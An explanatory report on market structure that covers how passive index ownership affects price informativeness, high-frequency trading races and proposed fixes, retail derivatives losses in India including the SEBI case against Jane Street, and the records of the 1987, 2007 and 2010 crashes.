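An investor who doubts that any stock picker, human or machine, can beat the market can buy an index fund. The fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the large US companies in the S&P 500, usually in proportion to their market value. Its manager does not study the companies or judge whether their prices are fair. Passive ownership, which includes shares held by index funds and by others who copy an index, has grown for decades, so economists can observe in real markets what happens to prices when many investors make the same trades without analysis.

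### How much of the market copies an index

At the end of 2025, index funds that invest in US companies held 19 percent of the US stock market, up from 11 percent in 2015, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). Actively managed funds held 11 percent, and individuals, pension funds, hedge funds and others held the rest. Index funds have a much larger share of the money in funds, with 63.8 percent of the assets in US stock funds in June 2026, according to the institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

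The 19 percent leaves out anyone who copies an index without running an index fund. A pension fund can buy the S&P 500 companies itself, and a manager who charges for picking stocks can hold nearly the same shares as the index. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) estimated the total from trading volume. When an index adds a company, everyone who tracks the index has to buy shares at about the same time. If the company makes up 0.1 percent of the index and the trackers buy $200 million of its shares, they must manage about $200 billion together.

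*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2022) gives the example of Lumentum Holdings, which moved from one Russell index to another on June 26, 2020. About 1.5 million Lumentum shares traded on an ordinary day, and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) needed to trade another 2.5 million to follow the Russell indexes. The actual volume was 12.6 million shares, 8.6 million more than ordinary trading and the ETFs account for.

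*Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024) reports that Chinco and Sammon's method gives a passive share of 33.5 percent for 2021, about twice what labelled index funds held that year. Chinco and Sammon attribute such gaps mainly to index trackers outside those funds. An earlier draft of their study put the share at 37.8 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Passive Stock Investors Are Bigger Market Force Than Thought, Study Says* (2022).

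Loualiche (2023), in a discussion of *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, warns that volume overstates the final trades if dealers pass the same shares back and forth. Sammon responds that there was little time for this on the 2020 reconstitution day, because about three-quarters of the trading happened at the close, compared with 14 percent twenty days earlier. The volume method gives a larger but less certain total than the firm minimum from labelled funds.

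Estimates for the whole world are lower. *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani, 2026) identified index investors by their holdings instead of their labels, and found that their share of world stock market value rose from 3.0 percent in 2004 to 16.9 percent in 2023.

### Whom the index funds replace

The effect of passive ownership on prices depends partly on what the new index investors did before. *How Competitive is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2024) gives a simple formula for this effect, in which the typical gap between price and value equals the typical size of noise traders' orders divided by how strongly other investors respond to the price.

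Suppose noise traders typically sell 1,000 more shares than they buy, and other investors together buy 200 more shares for each dollar the price falls below value. The price then has to fall $5 below value before those investors buy all 1,000.

- If a quarter of the noise trading moves into index funds, 750 shares need a buyer and the gap shrinks to $3.75.
- If a quarter of the other investors move instead, those who remain buy only 150 shares per dollar and the gap grows to $6.67.
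- If both happen, the gap is still $5.

Prices become more accurate when someone stops trading on tips and buys an index fund, and less accurate when a fund dismisses its analysts.

That calculation assumes that the remaining investors don't change their behavior. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model they do, because the number who do research depends on how profitable it is. *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) extends the model so that each investor chooses between indexing, active trading without private research and active trading with it. As indexing gets cheaper, more investors choose it and total research falls, but prices stay equally informative because people still pay for research whenever it is profitable. By Grossman and Stiglitz's formulas, though, fewer researchers can keep prices that informative only if noise trading shrinks in proportion. The result is therefore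 most plausible if index funds attract noise traders, such as careless stock pickers, as well as analysts.

Buss and Sundaresan's *More Risk, More Information* describes how passive ownership can make prices more informative. It makes it cheaper for companies to raise money, so they take on riskier projects, which gives active investors more reason to study them.

### How far the remaining investors step in

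Haddad and colleagues used the portfolios of US institutional investors to measure how an investor responds when a stock's other owners react less to its price. They measured each investor's elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the investor adds to a holding when its price falls by 1 percent. An index fund's elasticity is zero. When a stock's other owners have low elasticity, bargains last longer and an active investor has more reason to pursue them. Each investor owns many stocks with different co-owners, so the researchers could separate an investor's own style from the reaction to others. When the average elasticity of a stock's owners was lower by 1, an individual investor's was higher by about 3.

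Suppose three of ten equal investors, each with an elasticity of 1, switch to index funds. If the other seven did nothing, the market's elasticity would fall to 0.70. Instead, each of the seven raises its elasticity by three times the market's shortfall from 1, which reduces the shortfall until it settles at about 0.10. Each of the seven then has an elasticity of about 1.29, so the market's elasticity is about 0.90 (7 × 1.29 ÷ 10).

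In general, if a share α of investors stays active and χ is the strength of their response, the market's elasticity falls from 1 to

α(1 + χ) / (1 + αχ).

With α at 0.7, the formula gives:

| Strength of response (χ) | Elasticity of each active investor | Elasticity of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| unlimited | 1.43 | 1.00 |

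The last row shows the traditional view in finance, in which other investors always make up fully for a decline in active investing. Haddad and colleagues estimate that active investing shrank by 32 percent over about 20 years. In their full model, in which investors and stocks differ, this lowered elasticity by 11 percent, so the remaining investors made up for about two-thirds of the loss. An order unrelated to a company's value now moves its share price about 12 percent further than it would have without the decline.

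The estimated response ranged from 2.30 to 3.27 in different versions of the model, so the fall in the ten-investor example varies only between about 9 and 12 percent. In a simpler comparison of stocks whose passive ownership grew by different amounts, including through index changes, about a third of the loss was also not offset by other investors.

Elasticity measures how strongly investors trade against price changes, not how much they know. Haddad and colleagues found that stocks with less elastic owners had less informative and more volatile prices. But by their formula, the average price could have become more accurate if noise trading fell by more than 11 percent over the study period. They also found that active investors' elasticity, apart from any reaction to index funds, had been falling since 2007.

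### Three studies of index changes

Companies with many index investors differ from others in many ways, including size and age, so researchers look for events that change passive ownership but little else. Each June the index company Russell ranks US companies by market value. The largest 1,000 go into the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 into the Russell 2000. Companies just below the cutoff are among the largest in the Russell 2000, while those just above it are among the smallest in the Russell 1000, so index funds own a larger share of the companies just below.

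Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018), in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, used stocks' switches between the two Russell indexes to study how ETF ownership affects volatility. If many people sell an ETF, its price can drop below the value of the shares it holds. Traders then buy the ETF and sell the shares, which pushes down the shares' prices too. The increase in ETF ownership after a switch moved a typical stock from the middle of the volatility ranking to the 65th percentile. Most of the price effect of money flowing into or out of ETFs disappeared within 40 days, so it was mostly noise rather than faster price discovery. Franzoni, Moussawi and Ben-David (2019), in *An Improved Method to Predict Assignment of Stocks into Russell Indexes*, later reproduced Russell's ranking more accurately and confirmed the effect on volatility.

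In 2007 Russell changed its rule so that a company near the cutoff between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 stays in its old index unless its value moves outside a band around the cutoff. Coles and colleagues compared companies that moved just outside the band with companies that stayed just inside it, from 2007 to 2016. For example, one company might have lost 12.1 percent of its value and switched, while another lost 12.0 percent and stayed. Moving into the Russell 2000 raised index funds' holdings by about 2 percent of the company's shares and lowered active funds' holdings by a similar amount.

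Research on a company fell when its index ownership rose. Google searches for the company dropped by 3.8 percent, views of its filings on the SEC's website by 14.1 percent, and analyst reports by 10.8 percent. Volatility rose, as in the ETF study. But Coles and colleagues found no change in how efficient prices were, based on tests of whether past price movements predicted later ones, whether well-known mispricing patterns grew, and whether prices kept drifting after earnings reports.

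Sammon used a measure similar to Weller's jump ratio to estimate how much of the news in an earnings report was already in the price. Sammon compared companies that joined the S&P 500 with similar ones in the same industry, and companies that switched Russell indexes with others near the band, over the five years before and after the change. In both comparisons, more of the price change came at the announcement when passive ownership was higher.

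The published version of *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) concludes that 30 years of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level. That is a long extrapolation, because the index changes studied in the 2022 version each raised passive ownership by only about one percent of a company's shares.

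Coles and colleagues disagree with Sammon less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Coles and colleagues mostly tested how well prices absorb information that is already public, while Sammon tested how much information prices reflect before it becomes public. The results may also differ because Coles and colleagues followed companies for only one year after a switch, and analysts may take longer than that to drop a company or lose touch with it.

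Coles and colleagues could also have missed an effect of the size that Sammon reports. They calculate that their tests would reliably detect a change of a sixth to a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies. Sammon's estimate for the whole 30-year rise is about a sixth, and Coles and colleagues studied a rise of only about 2 percent of a company's shares. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different measures.

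Both studies found that higher passive ownership is associated with less research. In Sammon's data, a company with 15 percentage points more passive ownership had about 1.7 fewer analysts covering it, compared with an average of 8.6. Sammon's comparison also has a weakness, because companies that join the S&P 500 have usually been growing fast, and matching by industry and size may not remove every difference over the following five years. Passive ownership most likely made prices somewhat less predictive of upcoming news and somewhat more volatile, without visibly slowing their reaction to news.

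### From index funds to AI traders

Passive ownership concentrates decisions in a few firms. The five largest US fund firms managed 58 percent of mutual fund and ETF assets at the end of 2025, up from 35 percent in 2005, and they vote the shares they hold. Index companies choose which shares an index fund buys, and Becker and colleagues note that most US index money follows a small number of indexes. Customers' AI agents could concentrate decisions similarly if most of them ran on a few models. In both cases, many accounts would place the same order at the same time.

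Index funds and AI traders differ in how much they trade. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017) estimated that index funds owned 20 percent of the US market but did only about 5 percent of the trading. ETFs complicate this because their owners can trade them all day. Ben-David and colleagues put trading in ETF shares at about 35 percent of US stock market volume and found that this trading made the underlying stocks more volatile. An AI trader can be as active as an ETF's most active owners. In the memecoin experiment, each account consulted its model roughly 100 times a day.

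Index trades also follow public rules. Russell published its preliminary list of changes on June 5, 2020, three weeks before the funds had to trade, so other traders had time to prepare. Greenwood and Sammon describe early studies in which companies joining the S&P 500 gained about 3 percent around the announcement. Loualiche observes that prices no longer rise on announcement days, which suggests that traders have learned to supply the shares the funds need. Nobody announces what an AI trader will buy, and its owner has good reason to keep its instructions secret.

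Secrecy could weaken the response that limits the damage from index funds. In Haddad and colleagues' theory, investors respond less to how others trade when they can observe it only imprecisely. If χ were 1.5 instead of 3, the market in the ten-investor example would lose 15 percent of its elasticity instead of 10. AI could also strengthen the response by making it cheaper to study neglected companies. If χ were 10, the loss would be 4 percent. No one has measured which effect is larger.

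An index fund keeps its shares when prices fall, unless its customers withdraw their money. Some AI agents might sell, like those with automatic selling rules in Kohli's simulation. Suppose one of the ten investors is replaced by an agent that sells 1 percent of its holding whenever the price falls by 1 percent. The agent's elasticity is −1, and with χ at 3 the market's elasticity drops by about 5.4 percent, twice as much as if that investor had bought an index fund.

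Unlike an index fund, an AI trader may read a company's accounts and trade on what it finds. The decline in research associated with index funds therefore doesn't predict a similar decline around AI traders that analyze companies well. It is a closer guide to agents that hold whatever the market holds or repeat a common opinion. Even for these agents, the estimates of how much other investors step in come from changes that took place over years, and investors would not have that long to adjust if many agents sold within an hour.

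## Who loses to faster and better informed machines

People who buy an index fund and hold it for decades seldom pay trading costs. Frequent traders pay whenever the other side is faster or knows more, and the other side is now usually a program. Economists have good measurements of the cost of trading against faster traders on at least one exchange. Regulators have good data on how much individuals lose, but it is much harder to tell how much of those losses programs cause.

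### An offer that goes out of date

Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and an investor leaves an order on the London exchange to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. The price of contracts on the whole British market then jumps, and everyone watching can see that the share is now worth about £10.03. The investor sends a message to cancel the order, and several trading firms send orders to buy at £10.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. One firm's order arrives first and buys all 1,000 shares, which the firm can resell for a profit of about £20. The cancellation arrives a fraction of a second later, and the exchange rejects it because nothing is left to cancel.

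Economists call this latency arbitrage (latency means delay). In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker loses to customers who know more, but here everyone had the same information, and the slowest trader lost. Market makers are the most exposed because they leave offers open all day. They widen their spreads to cover the expected loss, so investors who never leave offers open also pay for it.

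The opportunity arises whenever two prices should move together and one moves first, as with a fund and the shares it holds, or the same share on two of the 16 US stock exchanges. It can also arise on a prediction market, where a bot that follows a live score could take people's offers before they hear about a goal.

### Why competition does not remove the cost

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that competition had not made arbitrage opportunities smaller or less frequent, although it usually shrinks easy profits. It had only raised the speed needed to catch them.

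Their model explains why. Suppose N firms are equally fast. One acts as market maker and the other N − 1 wait to take its outdated offers. When the asset's value jumps, the market maker tries to cancel and the others try to buy, and each of the N messages is equally likely to arrive first. Let P be the total value of the outdated offers over a day, and R what the market maker earns from ordinary customers through the spread. Then:

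- The market maker expects to earn R − P(N − 1)/N, because it loses all but one in N of the races.
- Each of the other firms expects to earn P/N.

If one role paid better, firms would switch to it, so the two amounts must be equal. That gives

R = P(N − 1)/N + P/N = P.

The number of firms does not affect how much ordinary customers pay. The market maker loses half the races when there are two firms and nine-tenths when there are ten, but customers pay P in both cases. A wider spread raises R and lowers P, because fewer price jumps are large enough to exploit, and the spread settles where R equals P.

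Firms then compete for P by spending on speed. A firm that buys a faster connection wins more races until its rivals buy one too. Then each firm wins the same share as before but has higher costs. No firm can safely stop spending, because it would lose races to faster rivals. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, customers end up paying for cables, microwave links and specialized chips that do not improve the prices they get.

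### Races on the London exchange

Until recently nobody could count these races, because ordinary market data include only successful orders. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a regulator's legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could identify who lost each race.

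The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Margins were so small that in about 4 percent of races the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later, but random delays inside the exchange's computers let it through first. Races accounted for about 22 percent of the value of FTSE 100 trading.

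The top three firms won about 55 percent of the races, and the top six won 82 percent. Those six also lost the most races because they entered nearly all of them. They took about 80 percent of the shares that changed hands in races but had supplied only 42 percent of the offers, so on balance they profited from slower traders.

The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost came to about 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade, out of an average trading cost of just over £3. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that a market design without races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. They conclude that "ordinary households need not worry about it" when they plan their savings. A fund that trades £1 billion a year, though, would pay about £53,000.

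"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races between high-speed traders are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, and it varies from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. The data are more than a decade old.

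Language-model traders can't compete in races like these, since a model takes far longer than a few millionths of a second to produce an answer. An agent that leaves standing offers for its owner will sometimes lose to a faster trader. Learned models could also create more races. Interpreting a complicated announcement takes skill, so the profit from it goes to whoever understands it best. If many firms ran similar models that reached the same reading at the same moment, the profit would go to whoever acted first. This is an inference from the model of Budish and colleagues, and nobody has measured the effect.

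### Small investors in ordinary shares

Most people who buy ordinary shares have gained from automation. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the speed race, accept this but note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over millionths of a second. The races therefore take back only part of what investors saved, but the later spending on speed has produced much less benefit.

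Small investors in the United States have another advantage. Their brokers send most of their orders to wholesale dealers instead of an exchange. The dealers usually pay a little more, or charge a little less, than the best price quoted on an exchange. They can afford to do this because small investors rarely know something the dealers don't. In the 90-or-110 example, a market maker whose customers include 20 percent informed traders must quote 98 and 102. A dealer who receives only small investors' orders, of which perhaps 2 percent are informed, could quote 99.8 and 100.2 and still break even.

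The saving is hard to judge because removing small orders from the exchange makes the exchange's own prices worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 customers are informed and 50 of the uninformed ones are small investors. If everyone trades on the exchange, small investors can buy at 102. If all 50 go to a dealer instead, 20 of the 50 customers left on the exchange are informed, and the quotes there widen to 96 and 104. A dealer who sells to small investors at 103 beats the exchange's price by 1, but they still pay 1 more than if everyone had traded in one place. They come out ahead only if competition between dealers pushes the price below 102. A better price than the exchange's therefore does not prove that small investors gain from the arrangement.

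### Indian options

Indian individuals who trade derivatives have done much worse than small investors in shares. Most of them trade index options, which pay out if a share index ends above or below a set level on a given date. More than half of index option trading takes place on the day the options expire, when a small move in the index can multiply an option's price or make it worthless.

A study for India's market regulator SEBI, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), found that 87.7 percent of individual traders lost money in the year to March 2026, down from 90.9 percent the year before. After costs, they lost ₹917 billion (about $9.5 billion), an average of ₹117,000 (about $1,200) each. Three-quarters of these traders declare an income below ₹500,000 a year.

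Before costs, one trader's loss in derivatives is another's gain, so the regulator can show where the money went:

| Group | Profit or loss before costs, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individuals | −₹722 billion |
| Firms trading their own money | +₹445 billion |
| Foreign funds | +₹139 billion |
| Companies | +₹81 billion |
| Partnerships | +₹30 billion |
| Mutual funds | +₹26 billion |
| Other domestic institutions | +₹2 billion |

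Over two years, 99 percent of the profits of foreign funds and of firms trading their own money went to those that used algorithms. Among the firms trading their own money, ten earned about three-quarters of the profits.

The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence about machines than it seems, because Patankar and Rath count a firm as an algorithm user if it placed at least one algorithmic order during the year, even if a person made every important decision. The comparison does show that firms without any algorithms, including more than half of the 693 firms trading their own money, earned almost nothing. Many of those 693 firms without algorithms may have been small, however.

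Individuals classified as algorithm users also lost money as a group. They made up about 15 percent of individuals and bore about 30 percent of all individuals' losses over the two years. Many were classified this way only because their broker's program closed their positions at the end of the day.

The figures also can't show whether speed or better information earned the professionals their money. A firm that sells options, like an insurer, profits if it charges more than it pays out on average. It needs good estimates and a lot of capital to do that, but it does not need to be faster than other traders. A patient human seller could earn the same kind of profit from buyers who overpay.

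### Losing by trading too much

Individuals paid about ₹250 billion in brokerage, taxes and other charges in the year to March 2026, more than a quarter of their total loss. They would have paid these charges even if everyone they traded with had been as slow and as badly informed as they were.

The rest grows with the number of trades. Suppose that an option costs ₹100, pays out ₹95 on average with a standard deviation of ₹150, and comes with ₹3 in charges, so a buyer loses ₹8 on average. Someone who buys one a month has about a 57 percent chance of being behind after a year. Someone who buys one every trading day has an 80 percent chance after a year, and about 95 percent after four years. The average loss per option is the same in each case, but good luck is less likely to outweigh it over many trades.

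SEBI's data fit this pattern. Outlook Business compares people who traded almost entirely in derivatives with people who mostly bought and sold shares. The first group lost an average of ₹207,000 each and the second ₹15,000. But the first group also traded about 54 times as much, ₹54.4 million per person against roughly ₹1 million. It lost about 40 paise for every ₹100 traded, while the second group lost about ₹1.50. So the first group's larger losses came from how much it traded. The comparison is rough because the groups may have traded different mixtures of futures and options.

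People do not seem to learn to avoid losses as they keep trading. NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), an article from a training institute that SEBI founded, reports that 91 percent of people who had traded for one year made losses, compared with 96.5 percent of those who had traded for four years in a row. The institute blames overconfidence, and people who had lost more than ₹1 million were as likely to continue as people who had gained that much. But in the worked example, the chance of a loss also rises with time, even though the buyer's beliefs and skill stay the same. If the institute's figures measure cumulative results, arithmetic could explain some of the rise.

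Of those who traded in all five years from 2021 to 2026, 0.5 percent made a profit every year. That is far more than luck would produce. If each person had an independent one-in-ten chance of a profit each year, only about one in 100,000 would profit in all five. A few individuals therefore probably have a real advantage, or follow a strategy that makes small profits in most years, such as selling options.

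This evidence does not isolate the machines' contribution, whereas the mixed laboratory markets could. The Indian data are consistent with programs making option prices fairer, by competing to sell options, or making them less fair.

### The case against Jane Street

In an interim order of July 3, 2025, SEBI alleged that the US trading firm Jane Street had made unlawful gains of about ₹48 billion, or $503 million, by manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares that many options are based on.

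SEBI alleges a two-part strategy, illustrated here with invented numbers. A firm buys enough bank shares to raise the index by 1 percent. While the index is high, the firm takes a large position in options that gain if the index falls. It then sells the shares, and the index drops back. If the firm loses ₹10 million on the shares and gains ₹100 million on the options, it is ₹90 million ahead. Most of that comes from people who bought options believing the rise was real. The scheme needs neither speed nor private research, and the firm's only information advantage is knowing what it will do next.

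Jane Street denies the charge. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the bank shares rose when the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm has also argued that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026).

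Large orders move prices on average, but other people's orders can outweigh them on any given day, so a rise in the shares while Jane Street sold would not settle the case. But trading in both markets at once is not suspicious in itself, because a firm that holds options often buys and sells the underlying shares to limit its risk. The case depends on whether the share trades made sense without the options profit.

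SEBI barred the firm from Indian markets and lifted the ban after the firm deposited the disputed sum, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading there. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the firm wants complete order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that those names are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion, and that its investigation is still under way. On October 21 the tribunal put off its decision on the request.

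The gains SEBI alleges equal only about 5 percent of what individuals lost before costs in the year to March 2025. Even if SEBI proves its whole case, manipulation by one firm can't explain why nine in ten of those individuals lost money.

### Auctions and delays

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the speed race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

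A tenth of a second is about 10,000 times the usual margin of victory in London, so the investor in the example with the outdated offer would nearly always cancel in time. An investor who was away and didn't cancel would be protected too, because several firms would want the 1,000 shares at £10.01 and none could win by being first. They would have to outbid one another until the price was close to £10.03. Firms would race only when news arrived just before the end of an interval.

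No trade can take place between batch auctions, so a longer interval gives slow traders more protection but makes prices slower to reflect news. In theory, batch auctions can also let market makers charge more than their costs even when they compete. Exchanges could avoid this by letting traders make their orders depend on how many others want to buy or sell in the same auction.

The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan, which moved toward faster trading. Between 2010 and 2014 its stock exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, which had mixed effects on price efficiency but improved the market overall. The 2020 switch from auctions to continuous trading improved prices for smaller companies, but according to Aldridge, faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in those companies lost more. The laboratory markets with arbitrage programs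 also had both better prices and larger losses for individuals.

Taiwan's result is weak evidence against the proposal of Budish and colleagues, because Taiwan held auctions every 5 seconds rather than every tenth of a second, as they propose. A 5-second wait can matter to someone who wants to react to news, but hardly anyone would notice a tenth of a second. Aldridge's simulation has the same problem. Traders as a group did 52 percent better on an ordinary exchange than in batch auctions, but that result depends on how much they lose by waiting, which would be almost nothing at such short intervals.

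Europe already has periodic auctions, but they run alongside continuous trading, so they are weak evidence of how a market made up only of auctions would work. The EU's markets regulator found that 99.9 percent of the orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere, and if every exchange switched to auctions, there would be no continuous market to supply those prices.

A speed bump, a milder remedy, delays orders by a fixed or random time. Its effect depends on which orders it delays. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. This helps investors who ask the exchange to keep their offers in line with the market price, because the exchange can update an offer before a fast trader's order gets through. It does not help an investor win a race to cancel, because the order of arrival stays the same.

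Other designs delay only traders who want to accept an offer, which gives market makers time to withdraw it. Canada's TSX Alpha exchange introduced a version of this in 2015, with a delay of one to three thousandths of a second that large standing offers could avoid. The delay reduces the losses that market makers pass on through the spread. But a market maker can also use the time to withdraw its offer when it sees a large genuine order arriving on another exchange, so the quoted price may disappear just as an investor tries to trade at it.

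Market rules may matter more as more traders learn from experience. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that learning programs will discover whatever a market rewards, whether speed, delay or manipulation, so regulators should examine the matching rules as well as the programs. The paper offers no experiments, but the simulated cartels support the general idea, since those programs stopped punishing one another once they could no longer see past prices.

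Batch auctions and speed bumps would do little for Indians who buy overpriced options, because most of their losses don't come from outdated offers. From November 2024 SEBI instead let each exchange offer weekly contracts on only one index, and it raised the minimum contract size. In the year to March 2026 the number of individual traders fell 18 percent, to 8.75 million, and their total losses after costs fell by the same proportion. SEBI does not claim that its rules caused the decline. By the end of that year, trading in index options had passed its earlier level, and the people who kept trading lost slightly more each.

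## What crash reports show about automated traders acting together

Losses to faster and better informed traders build up gradually, but in a crash a small investor can lose more than half the value of a holding in one trade. After the worst crashes, regulators and economists have studied trading records to find out who sold, who stopped buying and why prices recovered. Their reports are the best evidence on how automated traders behave together in a crash, although few of the programs involved were AI traders.

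### October 1987: selling by formula

In the 1980s many US pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance. A computer model calculated how much of a fund's money to hold in shares at each market level. When the market fell, the model lowered that amount and the provider sold, so that the fund would hold mostly cash before its losses grew too large. Most providers sold index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares.

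The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, estimated that funds managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares using such models. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. The market fell by about 10 percent between Wednesday, October 14, and Friday, October 16, after the government announced an unexpectedly large trade deficit and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for takeovers. The models therefore required at least $12 billion of sales (20 percent of $60 billion), but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that the funds still had to sell the rest, and some sold first.

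On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures that day, roughly 15 percent of the $41 billion that changed hands. Three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of the futures sales.

The market makers could not absorb the selling. Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a market maker with a duty to keep trading orderly. The specialists together had at most $3 billion to spend, and they bought $486 million of shares on Monday. In a sample of 50 large companies, 30 percent of specialists sold more than they bought on Monday, and 82 percent did on Tuesday. Away from the exchange, some dealers stopped answering their phones. Small investors struggled to reach their brokers, and the automatic systems that filled small orders in the 50 largest Nasdaq stocks were down for about 43 percent of Monday.

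When futures are cheaper than the shares they represent, index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings the prices back together. On Monday afternoon the exchange's order system jammed, and many arbitrageurs stopped making these trades. Futures fell far below share prices, which made the shares look expensive and gave possible buyers reason to expect further falls.

On Tuesday futures fell 27 percent in just over two hours. The recovery began that afternoon, when large companies announced share buybacks. The buybacks announced by evening totaled more than $6 billion. The Dow, which had lost 508 points on Monday, closed up 102. The Federal Reserve had also promised to keep the financial system supplied with cash.

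The CFTC (1988), the US futures regulator, doubted that portfolio insurance and arbitrage had driven prices down in a spiral. It thought the spiral described, at most, a brief realignment of futures and share prices caused by a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth. Share prices in London had already fallen 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which gives this view some support. But a change in investors' valuations doesn't explain why the Dow lost 11 percent in Monday's last hour, regained it at Tuesday's opening and lost it again by noon. Portfolio insurance probably explains the speed and violence of the crash better than it explains the whole fall.

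### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost money faster than they ever had, while the stock market as a whole hardly moved for the first few days. Their losses for the month ranged from 5 to 30 percent. These funds used statistical models to choose shares, and most were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought shares their models favored and sold short an equal value of others. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, and must buy them back later. A market-neutral fund profits if the shares it buys do better than the shares it sells short, whether the market rises or falls.

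Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because lenders wanted cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their selling lowered the prices of shares they owned, and their buying raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Other funds using similar methods held similar portfolios, so they lost on both sides. Some then cut their own positions, which moved the same prices further.

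Borrowing made small price movements dangerous. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund that bet on recent price trends, with $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money, would have lost about 31 percent of its own money in two days, even though the positions would have lost only about 4 percent of their value.

In a 2008 follow-up to *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, published under the same title, Khandani and Lo looked for signs that market makers had withdrawn. They simulated a simple market maker that, every five minutes, bought shares that had just fallen relative to the rest and sold shares that had just risen. It usually made money, because such movements tend to reverse. On August 8 it lost an average of 0.19 percent on positions held for five minutes and 0.62 percent on those held for an hour. They infer that high-frequency hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading,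 cut back that day and made prices more sensitive to the remaining sales.

Prices began to recover on Friday, August 10, and were nearly back to normal by Monday. A trader who had taken the opposite side on August 8 and held for five days would have earned about 8 percent. Funds that had reduced their positions to survive the week realized losses and missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they reconstructed the week from public prices, and they call their account a conjecture. The quick reversal fits it well, since prices can recover once a forced seller has finished, while the effect of bad news about companies would have lasted. If they are right, studying similar data and buying similar shares was enough to make the funds trade alike, even without sharing a program or talking to one another.

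### May 6, 2010: half an hour

The flash crash of 2010 began when a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. on a day when prices were already unsteady. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes this account from the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, who published it that year. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the group could have sold the contracts in one block or had a person manage the sale, but it chose a program that sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

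Tying sales to volume is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means many buyers. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and if 50,000 trade, it sells 4,500. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The program's formula counted these trades the same way as real demand, so the program sold faster.

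Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which had done about a third of trading before the crash. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than about 1,500, so neither group could take on a sale of 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders bought as prices began to fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the worst moment.

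The most important finding is that the high-frequency traders did not change their behavior during the crash. Their trades had the same relationship to price movements as on the days before it. They always held small positions and closed them quickly, which did no visible harm until a large seller needed buyers who would hold large positions. Testing a trading program on ordinary days would therefore not reveal this weakness.

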